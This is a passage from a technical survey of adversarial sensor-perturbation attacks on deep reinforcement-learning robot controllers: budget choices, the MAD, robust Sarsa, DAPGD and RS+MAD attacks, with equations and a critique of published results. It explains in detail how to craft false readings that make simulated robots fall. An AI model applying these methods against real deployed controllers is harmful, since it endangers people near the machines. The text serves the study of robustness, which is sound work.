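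The weights on an input that is always zero keep their random starting values, because the update to each first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. Ant has six such inputs out of 111, which probably make little difference, but with MuJoCo 2.0 it had 84. If the first-layer weights were similar in size, about three quarters of the attacker's influence on that layer would come through inputs that carry no information. An Ant result from that version could overstate the damage that false sensor readings can do, unless the attack leaves those inputs unchanged.

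### The published budgets

The standard values of ε come from the 2020 paper, except those for PPO on HalfCheetah and Ant, which come from the 2021 paper. The last column gives the maximum Euclidean length of the error in normalised units, which is ε√d for a state with d entries.

| Task | State size d | ε for PPO | ε for DDPG | ε√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.25 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
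| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | – | 0.62 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 1.58 (PPO), 2.11 (DDPG) |
| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 | – | 1.45 |
| InvertedPendulum | 4 | – | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Reacher | 11 | – | 1.5 | 4.97 |

The values have become conventional with little argument for them. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they set their budgets "similarly" to those of the year before. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) used the "commonly adopted values" in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*. Neither paper ties a value to the accuracy of a real sensor. The original team may have tuned ε to the difficulty of each task. Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, which fall over easily, have the smallest budgets. HalfCheetah can't fail by falling, Ant stands on four legs, and both have budgets at least twice as large. InvertedPendulum is a partial exception because its pole falls easily,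 but balancing it is a much simpler task.

In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target on a flat surface. Gym places the target at random within a circle of radius 20 centimetres, so each of its coordinates has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, whatever the policy does. With ε = 1.5, the attacker can shift the reported target by 15 centimetres along each axis. A policy given the wrong target will reach for the wrong place, however smooth its network is. A drop in reward on Reacher therefore mostly shows that the observation no longer contains the information the policy needs, whereas on Hopper an error of a fifth of a degree leaves nearly all of that information intact.

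Whether a budget of 0.075 is strict or lax thus depends on the task, and averaging losses across tasks would mix very different disturbances. Even on a single task, one ε gives only one point on the curve of return against ε, and the return can fall steeply just beyond it.

### The advantage of a longer state vector

Hopper and Humanoid have the same PPO budget, but Humanoid's state is 34 times as long. A policy with one linear output shows what the extra entries can do:

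a = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

The fast gradient sign method can change this output by

ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

Whether that is large depends on how much the output normally varies. If the normalised inputs are uncorrelated, each has a standard deviation of 1 and the output has a standard deviation of √(w₁² + … + w_d²). Dividing the attacker's change by this gives a number between ε, when only one weight is nonzero, and ε√d, when all the weights have the same magnitude. In this simple model, an attacker with ε = 0.075 can shift Hopper's output by up to 0.25 standard deviations and Humanoid's by up to 1.45.

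The comparison probably overstates the difference in practice. Many of Humanoid's 376 entries may have little influence on the torques. Only 27 of Ant's entries are positions and velocities. If its policy ignored the contact forces, the relevant length would be 0.15 × √27, or 0.78, half the value in the table.

Correlation between inputs helps the attacker. If two joint angles always move together in normal walking, so that z₁ = z₂, a policy that outputs their difference always outputs zero. An attacker who raises one reading by ε and lowers the other by ε changes that output by 2ε. Real gaits contain many looser correlations, such as the one between a joint's angle and its velocity. The box does not reflect them, because it limits each entry separately.

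With a Euclidean budget, the largest change in a linear output is the budget times √(w₁² + … + w_d²). If the inputs are uncorrelated and scaled to unit variance, this square root is the output's standard deviation. A budget of 0.25 then lets an attacker shift the output by a quarter of its standard deviation on Hopper, Humanoid or any other body, regardless of how many entries the state has. This makes Euclidean budgets easier to compare across bodies, though they also let the attacker put the whole error into one sensor.

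### Other ways to limit the attacker

Some recent work has gone back to Euclidean limits. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* limits the perturbation's Euclidean length to 0.3 on HalfCheetah and sometimes allows 0.5 during training. A perturbation of length 0.3 spread evenly over HalfCheetah's 17 state entries changes each by about 0.07. This is about half the usual maximum-norm budget for HalfCheetah, if the entries are on the same normalised scale as in the PPO tests.

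The paper's main proposal is to let the size of the error depend on the state, because a small error that is harmless while the robot is stable can be ruinous while it is recovering its balance. A learned critic estimates the return that would follow an error of each size. The attacker then looks for the largest error that preserves a chosen fraction of the gap between the unattacked return and the return under full attack. In tests with three random seeds, policies trained against errors of one fixed size performed well at that size but much worse at others. Policies trained against the adaptive errors, with 60 percent of the gap preserved, had higher returns at every non-zero error size tested. The method is for training, and would be confusing as a test because the attacker's strength would depend on the critic. Still, the results suggest that robustness at one ε is a poor guide to robustness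 at another.

An engineer could also set each limit in physical units, based on the accuracy of the sensors. If every angle sensor on Hopper were accurate to 0.1 degrees, the permitted error would be about half of what ε = 0.075 allows with the expert data for the torso, and one twenty-fifth for the foot. These limits would be the same for every policy on the same robot, so the gait would no longer affect the budget.

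Sensors also constrain how an error changes over time. Under the usual box, the error in Hopper's foot angle can jump from −2.5 to +2.5 degrees between control steps, which are 8 milliseconds apart. A controller that calculated velocity from successive angles would then have a velocity error of about 640 degrees per second. The box allows an error of only 25 degrees per second in the velocity entry, so the two entries could hardly come from the same sensor.

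Liang and colleagues added a limit on this kind of jump. If δₜ is the error at step t, the attacker has to satisfy both

‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

They usually set ε̄ to ε/5, so an error in one entry needs at least ten steps, or 80 milliseconds on Hopper, to move from one edge of the box to the other. Setting ε̄ to 2ε or more has no effect, because no two points in the box are further apart than that. With ε̄ = ε/5 applied to each entry, calculations from the expert data show that the change in Hopper's position errors implies velocity errors between 1.4 and 2.6 times the separate velocity allowance. Without this limit, they can be ten times larger. The limit removes the most implausible combinations of readings but still doesn't make the readings consistent.

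The extra restriction often strengthened the attack. Liang and colleagues trained adversaries with different values of ε̄ against WocaR-PPO, an earlier defence. The attack was effective at ε̄ = 0.02 and weakened as they loosened the limit. Every sequence of errors that satisfies a tight limit also satisfies a looser one, so loosening the limit cannot weaken the strongest possible attack. The adversaries with looser limits must therefore have missed stronger attacks that were available to them. Liang and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit narrows the search and favours errors that keep pushing the robot in the same direction, which disrupt its balance more than errors that alternate between left and right.

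## The maximal action difference attack, 2020

An attacker often has no usable action-value critic. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues proposed the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which needs only the policy network. It searches the box around the true state for the false state that changes the policy's action the most. Fan and colleagues later used the same idea to drive their wheeled vehicle off its track.

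### The bound behind the attack

MAD came out of a theorem about how much an attack can cost. The theorem measures changes in the policy's behaviour by total variation distance, which is 0 for two identical probability distributions and 1 for two that do not overlap. If V(s) is the value of a state without an attack and Ṽ(s) its value under the strongest adversary, then

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

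α = 2 [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] max|R|

where max|R| is the largest reward, in absolute size, that one step can bring. The proof treats the attacked policy as a second policy and applies a known limit on the gap between two policies' values. The 1 in the brackets covers reward lost immediately. The other term covers what the robot loses later because its different action took it into different states.

At γ = 0.99 the second term is 9,900, so α is about 19,800 max|R|. But a discounted return always lies between −100 max|R| and 100 max|R|, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200 max|R|. The theorem therefore gives no tighter limit than this once the total variation distance exceeds about 0.01. For a Gaussian policy with a fixed spread, that distance corresponds to a shift in the mean torque of about 2.5 percent of one standard deviation, and an attack that makes a robot stumble will usually shift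 the torques by much more.

Some tasks come close to the bound, so a more careful derivation could not make it much smaller in general. Suppose the correct action earns a reward of R at every step, and a single wrong action makes the reward −R from that step on. If the attack makes the policy choose the wrong action with probability 0.001 per step, the value falls by 18.2R, compared with a bound of 19.8R. A walking robot can correct most mistakes at the next step, so its real losses from small changes should be far below the bound.

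The direction of the inequality matters more to an attacker than the size of α. If the actions hardly change, the loss is small, which justifies the defence used by Zhang and colleagues, who trained SA-PPO with a penalty on changes in the actions. But the theorem does not imply that a large change in the actions causes a large loss. Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025) derived a similar bound in *SAJA*, an attack on teams of agents, and described the loss as "positively correlated" with the action difference. That does not follow, because an upper bound on the loss still allows the actions to change a great deal without any loss.

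### From distributions to torques

Total variation distance has no simple formula for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The two are linked by TV ≤ √(KL/2). For Gaussian policies with k torques and the same covariance Σ in both states, the KL divergence is

½ [ log(|Σ|/|Σ|) + tr(Σ⁻¹Σ) + (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ)) − k ]

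The logarithm is 0 and the trace is k, which cancels the −k. Without the factor of a half, the attacker's problem is to maximise

D(ŝ) = (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ)) over ŝ in B(s)

The substitution costs nothing here. With equal covariances the total variation distance also rises steadily with D, so the same false state maximises both.

DDPG's policy outputs a single action for each state, so the total variation distance between its outputs at s and ŝ is 0 if the two actions are identical and 1 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues therefore treated the policy as if it added the same small Gaussian noise to every action. The objective then reduces to the squared distance ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖², which is the formula for D with Σ = I.

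For PPO and TRPO, Σ⁻¹ weights the torques differently. If Σ is diagonal with standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and so on, D is the sum of (Δμᵢ/σᵢ)². Take two joints with σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. A change of 0.1 in the first torque adds 1 to D, but the same change in the second adds 0.04. The attack therefore favours joints whose torques the policy varies little. This is somewhat reasonable, because training tends to reduce the random variation in a torque if that variation lowers return, so a small σ suggests that precision matters at that joint. Only the ratios between the σᵢ affect the attack, so Σ makes no difference when there is a single torque.

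The commands on GitHub for testing the 2021 policies switch off random sampling, so the robot always executes the mean action. In those tests Σ has no effect on how the robot moves and serves only as a set of weights for the attacker.

### Starting where the gradient is zero

The gradient of the objective is

∇D(ŝ) = 2 (∂μ/∂ŝ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

At ŝ = s the last factor is zero, which makes the gradient zero too. The gradient must vanish there because the action difference is smallest at the true state, so projected gradient descent started from that state would never move.

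Zhang and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each gradient. Starting from the true state, the attacker repeats these operations T times:

1. Compute the gradient of −KL at the current point and add √(2/(βη)) ξ, where ξ is standard normal noise, η is the step size and a larger β means less noise.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry.
3. Move each entry of the state by η in the direction opposite to its sign.
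4. Clip each entry to within ε of its true value.

The gradient is zero in the first round, so the noise alone decides the signs and every entry moves by η in a random direction. This changes the policy's output slightly, which makes the gradient nonzero, and later rounds increase the difference. The attacker takes the sign after adding the noise, so the noise matters only where it flips a sign, whereas textbook SGLD keeps the size of both the gradient and the noise.

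With ε = 0.075 and ten steps of 0.0075, an entry that starts in the right direction can reach the edge of the box, but one whose first step is wrong ends at 0.06 even if the other nine are correct. A larger step size lets such an entry reach the edge too, and clipping keeps it inside the box. Zhang and colleagues found ten SGLD steps enough when they used the same search to train their defended policies.

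*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* avoids the flat starting point differently. Its one-step attack, tested on HalfCheetah, draws a random target action near the original one and moves the observation to bring the policy's output closer to it. The target differs from the current action, so the gradient is not zero. The version of MAD printed in *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a zero perturbation and adds no noise, so the perturbation would stay at zero if the code followed it exactly. The measured actions clearly changed, so the code probably started elsewhere, or rounding errors or randomness in the agent gave the attack its first direction.

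### Two directions with the same score

The two-input example used earlier for the critic-guided attack shows MAD's main weakness. In that example, a = −2s₁ − s₂, the value is −(a + 0.5)² and the true state is (0.2, −0.1). The example has only one torque, so D is proportional to the squared change in a. The four corners of the box compare as follows.

| Error in the two inputs | Torque | Squared change | Value |
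|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.300 | 0 | −0.040 |
| both lowered by 0.075 | −0.075 | 0.051 | −0.181 |
| both raised by 0.075 | −0.525 | 0.051 | −0.001 |
| first raised, second lowered | −0.375 | 0.006 | −0.016 |
| first lowered, second raised | −0.225 | 0.006 | −0.076 |

Lowering both inputs and raising both inputs each change the torque by 0.225, so they score equally under MAD. Lowering them more than quadruples the shortfall from the best possible value, while raising them nearly removes it. The random first step determines which of the two the attacker reaches. With ten steps of 0.0075, two of the four equally likely first steps lead towards the harmful corner and two towards the helpful one. The average value over these four cases is −0.087, 0.047 lower than with no attack. The critic-guided attack lowers the value by 0.141, about three times as much.

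This holds beyond the example because the policy is roughly linear within a small box, so errors δ and −δ change the action by about the same amount in opposite directions. The attack draws new noise at every control step, so it can push the robot one way and then the other 8 milliseconds later, and some of those pushes will cancel out.

On a robot with several joints, the attack changes the combination of torques that responds most strongly to false readings, whether or not the gait depends on that combination. An attacker with a good action-value critic could score both ŝ and its mirror image and use whichever scores lower. Zhang and colleagues also tried combining MAD with their critic-guided robust Sarsa attack.

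### Other ways to measure the difference

Several later attacks also maximised a change in behaviour but measured it differently. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented the main one for state vectors, distribution-aware projected gradient descent (DAPGD), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*. They objected to attacks that sample one action from the policy and push the output away from it. In a continuous action space, actions near the sampled one can be nearly as good, so moving away from it may change the robot's behaviour very little.

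DAPGD compares the whole distributions through the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little they overlap:

−ln ∫ √( π(a|ŝ) π(a|s) ) da

Duan and colleagues attacked TRPO policies that steer a simulated car using lidar and motion sensors. The car has to reach a target in the Goal task, follow a circular path in Circle, and press buttons in Button. The attacker starts from the true state plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.001, takes 50 or 100 gradient-sign steps of 2/255, and may change each input by up to 0.1. They averaged each return over 1,000 episodes in three experiments. The strongest competing attack in every task was TPGD, which in image classification maximises the KL divergence between a network's outputs for the clean and the altered image.

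| Task | No attack | TPGD | DAPGD | How much more return DAPGD removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 | 6.5% |
| Circle | 42.1 | 33.8 | 33.4 | 4.8% |
| Button | 9.1 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 45% |

The last column averages 18.67 percent, the improvement that Duan and colleagues report for undefended policies, and most of it comes from Button. In Goal, the gap of 0.4 is smaller than the reported spread of either attack. For policies retrained against PGD, the reported average improvement is 25.38 percent. That number follows from the figures only if losses are measured from the return under a 50-step PGD attack instead of the return with no attack, which makes the same gaps look larger. The headline figure of 22.03 percent is the average of 18.67 and 25.38.

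MAD already compares whole distributions, but Duan and colleagues grouped Zhang and colleagues' work with methods based on sampled actions and left MAD out of the seven attacks they compared with their own. If the covariance is the same in every state, the Bhattacharyya distance is D/8 and the KL divergence is D/2. Their gradients have the same signs, so DAPGD and a noiseless MAD take identical steps from the same starting point. On Button, Duan and colleagues found that attacks using the Bhattacharyya distance did more damage than those using the KL divergence or two other measures. With a fixed covariance, the advantage over KL could only be chance or a numerical effect. If the policy's spread varies with the state, the two attacks can differ, because the attacker can change the spread as well as the mean.

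Guo and colleagues instead added the critic back. Their loss combines an action distance with a Q value, and they tested it on small teams of simulated predators that each observe 16 or 30 numbers. The attacker may change the observations by 0.02 and the actions directly by 0.05. In 15 settings with defended teams, the action distance alone did more damage than the critic alone in 10, and the combined loss did the most damage in 12. The gaps are mostly a few points on team rewards of about 120 to 315, with standard errors of around 1.5 to 2, so many could be due to chance.

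The "distance only" loss still included a critic term with a weight of one millionth. Where the distance has no gradient, this term sets the signs of the first step, because a sign step uses only the gradient's sign, not its size. The critic term therefore probably determined the direction of the observation attack, and the distance term carried it further. This would remove the random choice of direction in MAD, and it makes the comparison a poor test of distance alone.

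*BadWAM* (2026) extended the idea from one action to a sequence. It attacks robot controllers that predict both future images and a sequence of actions. The attack alters the camera image to change the whole sequence of actions as much as possible, which reduced one controller's task success from 96.5 to 43.1 percent.

### When a large change in action lowers the return

MAD should work best when the unattacked action is already close to the best one, because a change in either direction then lowers the return. This is the case at the true state (0.25, 0) in the two-input example, where the critic's gradient is zero but both of the corners MAD favours lower the value. MAD is therefore useful where a well-trained policy makes the critic's gradient uninformative.

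Near its maximum, Q falls by about ½ ΔᵀHΔ when the action changes by Δ, where the matrix H describes how sharply Q curves. MAD maximises ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ. If H were proportional to Σ⁻¹, the reachable action that differs most by this measure would also be the most harmful. On a walking robot, H can be only roughly proportional to Σ⁻¹, because H changes during each stride while Σ stays the same. For example, knee torque matters a lot when the foot is carrying the robot's weight, and usually less when the foot is in the air.

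Still, the rough match can be enough to lower the return substantially. According to the notes on GitHub, the undefended PPO policy for Ant had a return of around 1,500 under MAD, compared with above 5,000 under random noise or the V-guided attack.

A large change in the action may have no effect if the motor cannot carry it out. A Gaussian policy's mean can lie outside the torque limits. If the mean is already 1.5 and the motor accepts at most 1, raising it to 2.5 increases MAD's score without changing the robot's movement. When several actions are equally good, such as going left or right around an obstacle, the attacker can also change the action a lot without lowering the reward much.

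Wang and colleagues compared MAD and DAPGD directly, though on agents that receive images and carry a memory from frame to frame. On a simulated walker, the two attacks changed the action distribution by almost the same amount, with KL divergences of 0.753 for MAD and 0.775 for DAPGD. MAD reduced the return from 952 to 935, and DAPGD reduced it to 773, a loss about ten times as large. In the survival game Crafter, DAPGD caused the largest action change, 1.96, and cut the reward from 10.1 to 9.1. Wang and colleagues' own critic-guided attack changed the actions by only 0.33 but cut the reward to 7.1. Each result averages only five episodes, but a tenfold difference in loss at nearly the same KL divergence is hard to reconcile with the idea that the size of the action change determines the damage.

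The timing of an attack can also matter. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a small grid world in which one final square gives a reward of 1 and another gives −1. The best and worst routes both pass through a certain square and exit it to the right, so an adversary who wants the worst result has to leave the agent's action alone there. An attack that always pushes the policy away from its usual action can divert the agent from the route that leads to −1. MAD is such an attack, since it maximises the difference at every step and cannot detect when the agent's current action already serves the attacker.

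The same limitation affects tests of defended policies. SA-PPO's training penalises the quantity MAD tries to maximise, so MAD tests the defence against the attack it was built to resist. One SA-PPO Hopper policy kept about 3,440 of its 3,700 return under MAD, but only about 1,240 under the robust Sarsa attack. MAD's objective also leaves out the separate safety limits that some controllers have. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses MAD as a baseline and calls it "reward- and cost-agnostic", where cost means violations of the safety limits.

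## The robust Sarsa attack, 2020

The MAD attack cannot distinguish a change in torque that trips the robot from one that steadies it. An action-value critic can estimate the difference, but PPO and TRPO do not train one. Zhang and colleagues' other new attack of 2020, robust Sarsa (RS), trains such a critic for the finished policy and uses it to choose the false readings. "Robust" refers to the critic, whose training penalizes sharp changes in estimated value when the action changes slightly.

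### Learning Q from a fixed policy

Sarsa is an older reinforcement learning method, named after the five items it learns from: a state s, an action a, a reward r, the next state s′ and the next action a′. It differs from the better-known Q-learning only in the choice of a′, according to *State Action Reward State Action (SARSA)*, a documentation page for the reinforcement learning library skrl. Q-learning assumes the next action will be the one with the highest estimated value, while Sarsa uses the action the policy actually takes. An attacker needs Sarsa's estimate because the victim will keep following its current policy, whether or not that policy is optimal.

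Training moves the estimate Q(s,a) towards the target r + γQ(s′,a′). Suppose one step of a Hopper episode earns a reward of 3, γ is 0.99, and the critic's estimates are 252 for the current state and action and 250 for the next. The target is 3 + 0.99 × 250 = 250.5. The current estimate is 1.5 above the target, so training lowers it.

In ordinary Sarsa, the policy favours actions with high Q values, so every update to Q also changes the policy. The attack keeps the victim's weights fixed, so the critic only has to learn the Q values of one policy. Zhang and colleagues found that a single Q network was usually enough and converged faster than the pair of networks that some algorithms use for stability.

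To score a torque with PPO's own critic, V, the attacker would have to apply the torque in a simulator and evaluate V at the next state. That gives no gradient with respect to the torque unless the attacker can differentiate the simulator. A Sarsa critic takes the torque as an input, so the attacker can compute the gradient directly from the critic.

The critic needs data with different torques in similar states to learn how the value depends on the torque. PPO and TRPO victims provide this because they sample each torque around a mean, and the PPO commands on GitHub leave this sampling on while the critic trains. DDPG victims are deterministic, so unless the attacker adds noise, the critic has to infer the torque's effect from similar states in which the policy output different torques.

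### The loss and its smoothness term

The critic's weights θ minimise a sum over recorded steps i:

L(θ) = L_TD(θ) + λ L_smooth(θ)

L_TD(θ) = Σᵢ [ rᵢ + γQ(sᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]²

L_smooth(θ) = Σᵢ max over â within ρ of aᵢ of [ Q(sᵢ, â) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ) ]²

The first part is the square of the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the target and the current estimate. The second part, weighted by λ, is the largest squared change in Q for any action within a radius ρ of the recorded one. The radius ρ applies to actions and is used only while training the critic. The budget ε still limits the false readings.

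The two-input example from the earlier attacks shows why the first part is not enough. In that example a = −2s₁ − s₂, the true value is −(a + 0.5)², and the torque in the true state is −0.3. Suppose the learned critic has a small ripple on top of the true value:

0.01 sin(100(a + 0.3))

The ripple changes the estimate by at most 0.01, so it barely affects the temporal-difference error. But its slope can be as steep as 1. At a = −0.3, the true slope of the value is −0.4, while the critic's slope is +0.6. A one-step attack at ε = 0.075 therefore raises both inputs instead of lowering them, and the robot's torque becomes nearly perfect. An attack with ten steps of 0.0075 also fails. The first step moves the torque to −0.3225, where the critic's slope is about −0.98, so the second step undoes the first. After ten steps, the reading is back at the true state.

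According to the notes on GitHub, attackers should check that the critic's loss is close to zero at the end of training. This is a sensible way to detect a badly trained critic, but the temporal-difference error would not reveal this ripple.

The smoothness term penalises the ripple. When ρ is very small, the largest change in Q is roughly the slope times ρ. For torques near −0.3, the ripple raises the average squared slope from 0.16 to about 0.66, so it accounts for most of the penalty.

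The penalty also flattens the true slope. Take a simple model with one torque that has a standard deviation of σ in the data, a true slope of k and fixed targets. The slope that minimises the loss is

k σ² / (σ² + λρ²)

With σ = ρ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the critic learns half the true slope. This doesn't weaken the attack in the example, because each step uses only the sign of the gradient. But on a robot with several joints, the penalty may shrink some slopes more than others and so change the direction of the attack.

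### Bounding the largest change

The maximum in L_smooth is hard to compute because Q is a neural network. A search with gradient steps could miss the largest change and leave a dip in the critic. Zhang and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound on the maximum, because if the bound is small, the true change must be small too. They compute the bound with a convex relaxation, which replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with a simple region, such as the area between two straight lines, that contains every output the unit can produce for the permitted inputs.

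Some relaxations are much looser than others. Consider a tiny critic with two units:

Q = max(0, a + 0.5) + max(0, −a)

Let a be −0.3 and ρ be 0.1, so the torque can be anywhere from −0.4 to −0.2. The first unit's output then lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the second's between 0.2 and 0.4. Their sum, Q, is exactly 0.5 throughout, because one unit rises by as much as the other falls. Interval bound propagation, the method that takes the least compute, adds the two ranges and so only bounds Q between 0.3 and 0.7. Expressing each unit as a linear function of the torque instead reduces the bound on the change in Q from 0.2 to 0.

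Interval bound propagation takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network, but its loose bounds can make training unstable. Zhang and colleagues' standard scheme combined it with a linear method, which was a few times slower than an ordinary pass. That slowdown is manageable for policies and critics this small.

The radius ρ starts at 0 and grows to its final value during training. At ρ = 0 the smoothness term vanishes, so the critic first learns by plain Sarsa. Starting with the full radius could leave the attacker with no gradient to follow, because the bound for a randomly initialised network can be very loose over a wide range of actions, and the easiest way to reduce it is to make Q ignore the action.

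### Choosing the false readings

Once the critic is ready, the attacker freezes it and runs the corrected critic-guided update with the new Q:

sᵏ⁺¹ = Proj( sᵏ − η · sign( (∂π/∂sᵏ)ᵀ ∂Q/∂a ) ), with ∂Q/∂a taken at the true state s and a = π(sᵏ)

For a PPO or TRPO victim, π is the mean action. In the two-input example, a smoothed critic with half the true slope still has a negative slope at a = −0.3, so the attacker lowers both inputs by 0.075, the most harmful choice in the box.

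The attacker needs recorded episodes of the victim, the reward at each step and the gradient of the policy network. The attacker does not need the critic from the victim's training, so the attack also works on weights copied from a deployed controller. The rewards are not hard to estimate, because an observer could estimate Hopper's speed and see whether it has fallen.

An attacker who can alter the torques instead of the readings does not even need the policy's gradient. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that such an attacker could learn Q by watching the robot and search directly for a nearby torque with a low Q value. This black-box attack falls outside the SA-MDP.

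The recorded episodes also weaken the attack. They come from an unattacked victim, so a good walker is rarely close to falling in them. As the false readings push the robot off balance, it enters states on which the critic has had little training, just when a well-chosen error could make it fall. Like any critic of the unattacked policy, it also does not account for later attacks, so it cannot identify an error that is effective only in combination with them.

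### With and without the smoothness term

Zhang and colleagues tested the smoothness term by attacking the same victim policies with a plain Sarsa critic and with a robust one. These are the mean returns and standard deviations over 50 episodes for the undefended policies.

| Victim | Plain Sarsa critic | Robust Sarsa critic |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 2,757 ± 604 | 779 ± 33 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 2,225 ± 1,439 | 914 ± 54 |
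| PPO, Humanoid | 716 ± 166 | 1,036 ± 420 |
| DDPG, Ant | 700 ± 305 | 336 ± 283 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 1,362 ± 1,468 | 606 ± 124 |
| DDPG, InvertedPendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 92 ± 1 |
| DDPG, Walker2d | 951 ± 1,146 | 959 ± 1,001 |
| DDPG, Reacher | −24.1 ± 7.2 | −21.7 ± 5.1 |

The difference between the critics is clearest on InvertedPendulum, which gives a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up. The pole stayed up for all 1,000 steps in every episode when the attack used the plain critic, but fell after about 92 steps, with almost no variation, when it used the robust one. On PPO Hopper, the attack cut the unattacked return of 3,168 by about 13 percent with the plain critic and about 75 percent with the robust one.

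The standard deviations changed too. PPO Walker2d's return under the plain critic was 2,225 ± 1,439, which suggests the robot fell early in some episodes and kept walking in others. Under the robust critic the standard deviation was only 54, so the attack must have succeeded nearly every time.

Three victims did better against the robust critic. For DDPG Walker2d, the difference of 8 is negligible next to standard errors of around 150. For Reacher, the difference is about two standard errors. PPO Humanoid is a real exception, with a difference of 320, or about five standard errors. Still, Humanoid earns a large bonus for staying up, so a return of 1,036 means that it too usually fell early.

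The team made 25 such comparisons, including those on the defended policies. The robust critic gave the lower return in 19, the higher in five, and the same in one. A weak critic can mislead a tester about how robust a defended policy is. Two versions of SA-PPO on Humanoid, which differ in how they compute their training penalty, looked equally robust under the plain critic, with returns of 6,115 and 6,241. Under the robust critic, their returns were 6,200 and 4,707.

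The comparison is flawed because the team tried several values of λ for the robust critic and kept the one that did the most damage, whereas a plain critic has no λ or ρ to vary. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more attempts. A cleaner test would train the same number of plain critics from different random starting weights and keep the best one. Luck alone seems unlikely to explain a drop from 1,000 to 92 on InvertedPendulum, but it could explain part of the smaller gaps.

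The paper also gives inconsistent budgets for the same robust Sarsa returns on Hopper, with ε = 0.05 in the PPO ablation and 0.075 in the main results. The value of 0.075 is probably right, since Zhang and colleagues used it again in 2021 and measured a similar return of 794 under RS. If 0.05 is only a misprint, the comparison with the plain critic is unaffected. But if the team ran the plain critic at 0.05 and copied the robust results from runs at 0.075, the plain critic had a budget one third smaller, and the Hopper comparison exaggerates the benefit of smoothness.

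### Combining RS with MAD

Zhang and colleagues' combined attack, RS+MAD, looks for the false state that minimises

α Q(s, π(ŝ)) − (1 − α) KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ) )

where Q is the robust Sarsa critic and α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is RS alone, and at α = 0 it is MAD alone.

If the attack starts at the true state without noise, the critic sets the direction of the first step, as in Guo and colleagues' combined loss. The KL term then usually moves the action further in that direction, which helps where the critic becomes flat partway through the search. But if the critic has the wrong slope at the starting point, the whole attack can go in the wrong direction.

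The right α depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose Q varies by 100 within the box and the KL divergence by 1. The two parts have equal influence when α × 100 = (1 − α) × 1, so α should be about 0.01. Zhang and colleagues recommend balancing the two parts but say that α is typically close to 1 because Q can be much larger than the action difference. Under their formula, a large Q requires an α close to 0. An α close to 1 makes sense when normalised rewards keep Q small and the KL divergence is large.

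The code may define the ratio the opposite way from the paper. The DDPG notes on GitHub recommend finding the best Sarsa critic first and then trying a "non-zero" ratio to strengthen the attack, which implies that zero means RS alone. A value of α copied between the paper and the code could therefore multiply the wrong term.

The team tried several values of α and reported the lowest return. The search must have left out α = 1 with the best critic, because including that combination would have made RS+MAD at least roughly as effective as RS. Instead, the DDPG Hopper policy kept a return of 2,056 under RS+MAD, compared with 606 under RS.

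### Thirty critics for each victim

The strength of RS depends on λ and the final value of ρ, and the best values differ between victims. The search script on GitHub tries six values of ρ from 0.02 to 0.3 and five values of λ from 0.1 to 10. It trains a critic for each of the 30 combinations, attacks the victim with each critic and keeps the lowest mean return.

The grid covers a wide range of smoothing. In the one-torque model with σ = 0.1, the weakest setting keeps 99.6 percent of the true slope, so the result is almost a plain Sarsa critic. The strongest keeps about 1 percent, which leaves the critic nearly flat. A broad search is useful because the attacker can't know in advance how jagged a particular critic will be.

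It also takes fairly little compute. According to the PPO notes on GitHub, training one critic takes "a few minutes". At five minutes each, training 30 critics in sequence takes two and a half hours, and the scripts can train many in parallel. Testing each critic for 50 episodes adds 1,500 episodes. On Hopper that is up to 1.5 million simulated steps, although early falls will reduce this a lot. The victim trained for 2 million steps. An attacker with a simulator could do all this easily, but collecting the episodes on a physical robot would take noticeable effort.

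The computation required grows with the number of policies a study tests. Running the full search on all 21 agents that Zhang and colleagues trained for each setting in 2021 would require training 630 critics for one algorithm on one task.

Reporting only the strongest of the 30 critics is standard when measuring robustness, but it makes the attack look slightly stronger than it is. If all 30 critics were equally strong and each mean return had a standard error of 77, as for the unattacked PPO Hopper policy, the lowest of the 30 means would fall about 160 below the true mean by chance. The tester can remove this bias by running the chosen critic again on new episodes.

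Comparing attack methods is more difficult because Zhang and colleagues list the best of 30 RS critics beside MAD, the V-guided attack and random noise, none of which had a comparable search. A search over MAD's settings, such as the number of steps, the step size and the amount of noise, might have made it stronger. The learned adversaries in the same comparison had the advantage of 100 to 200 training runs per victim.

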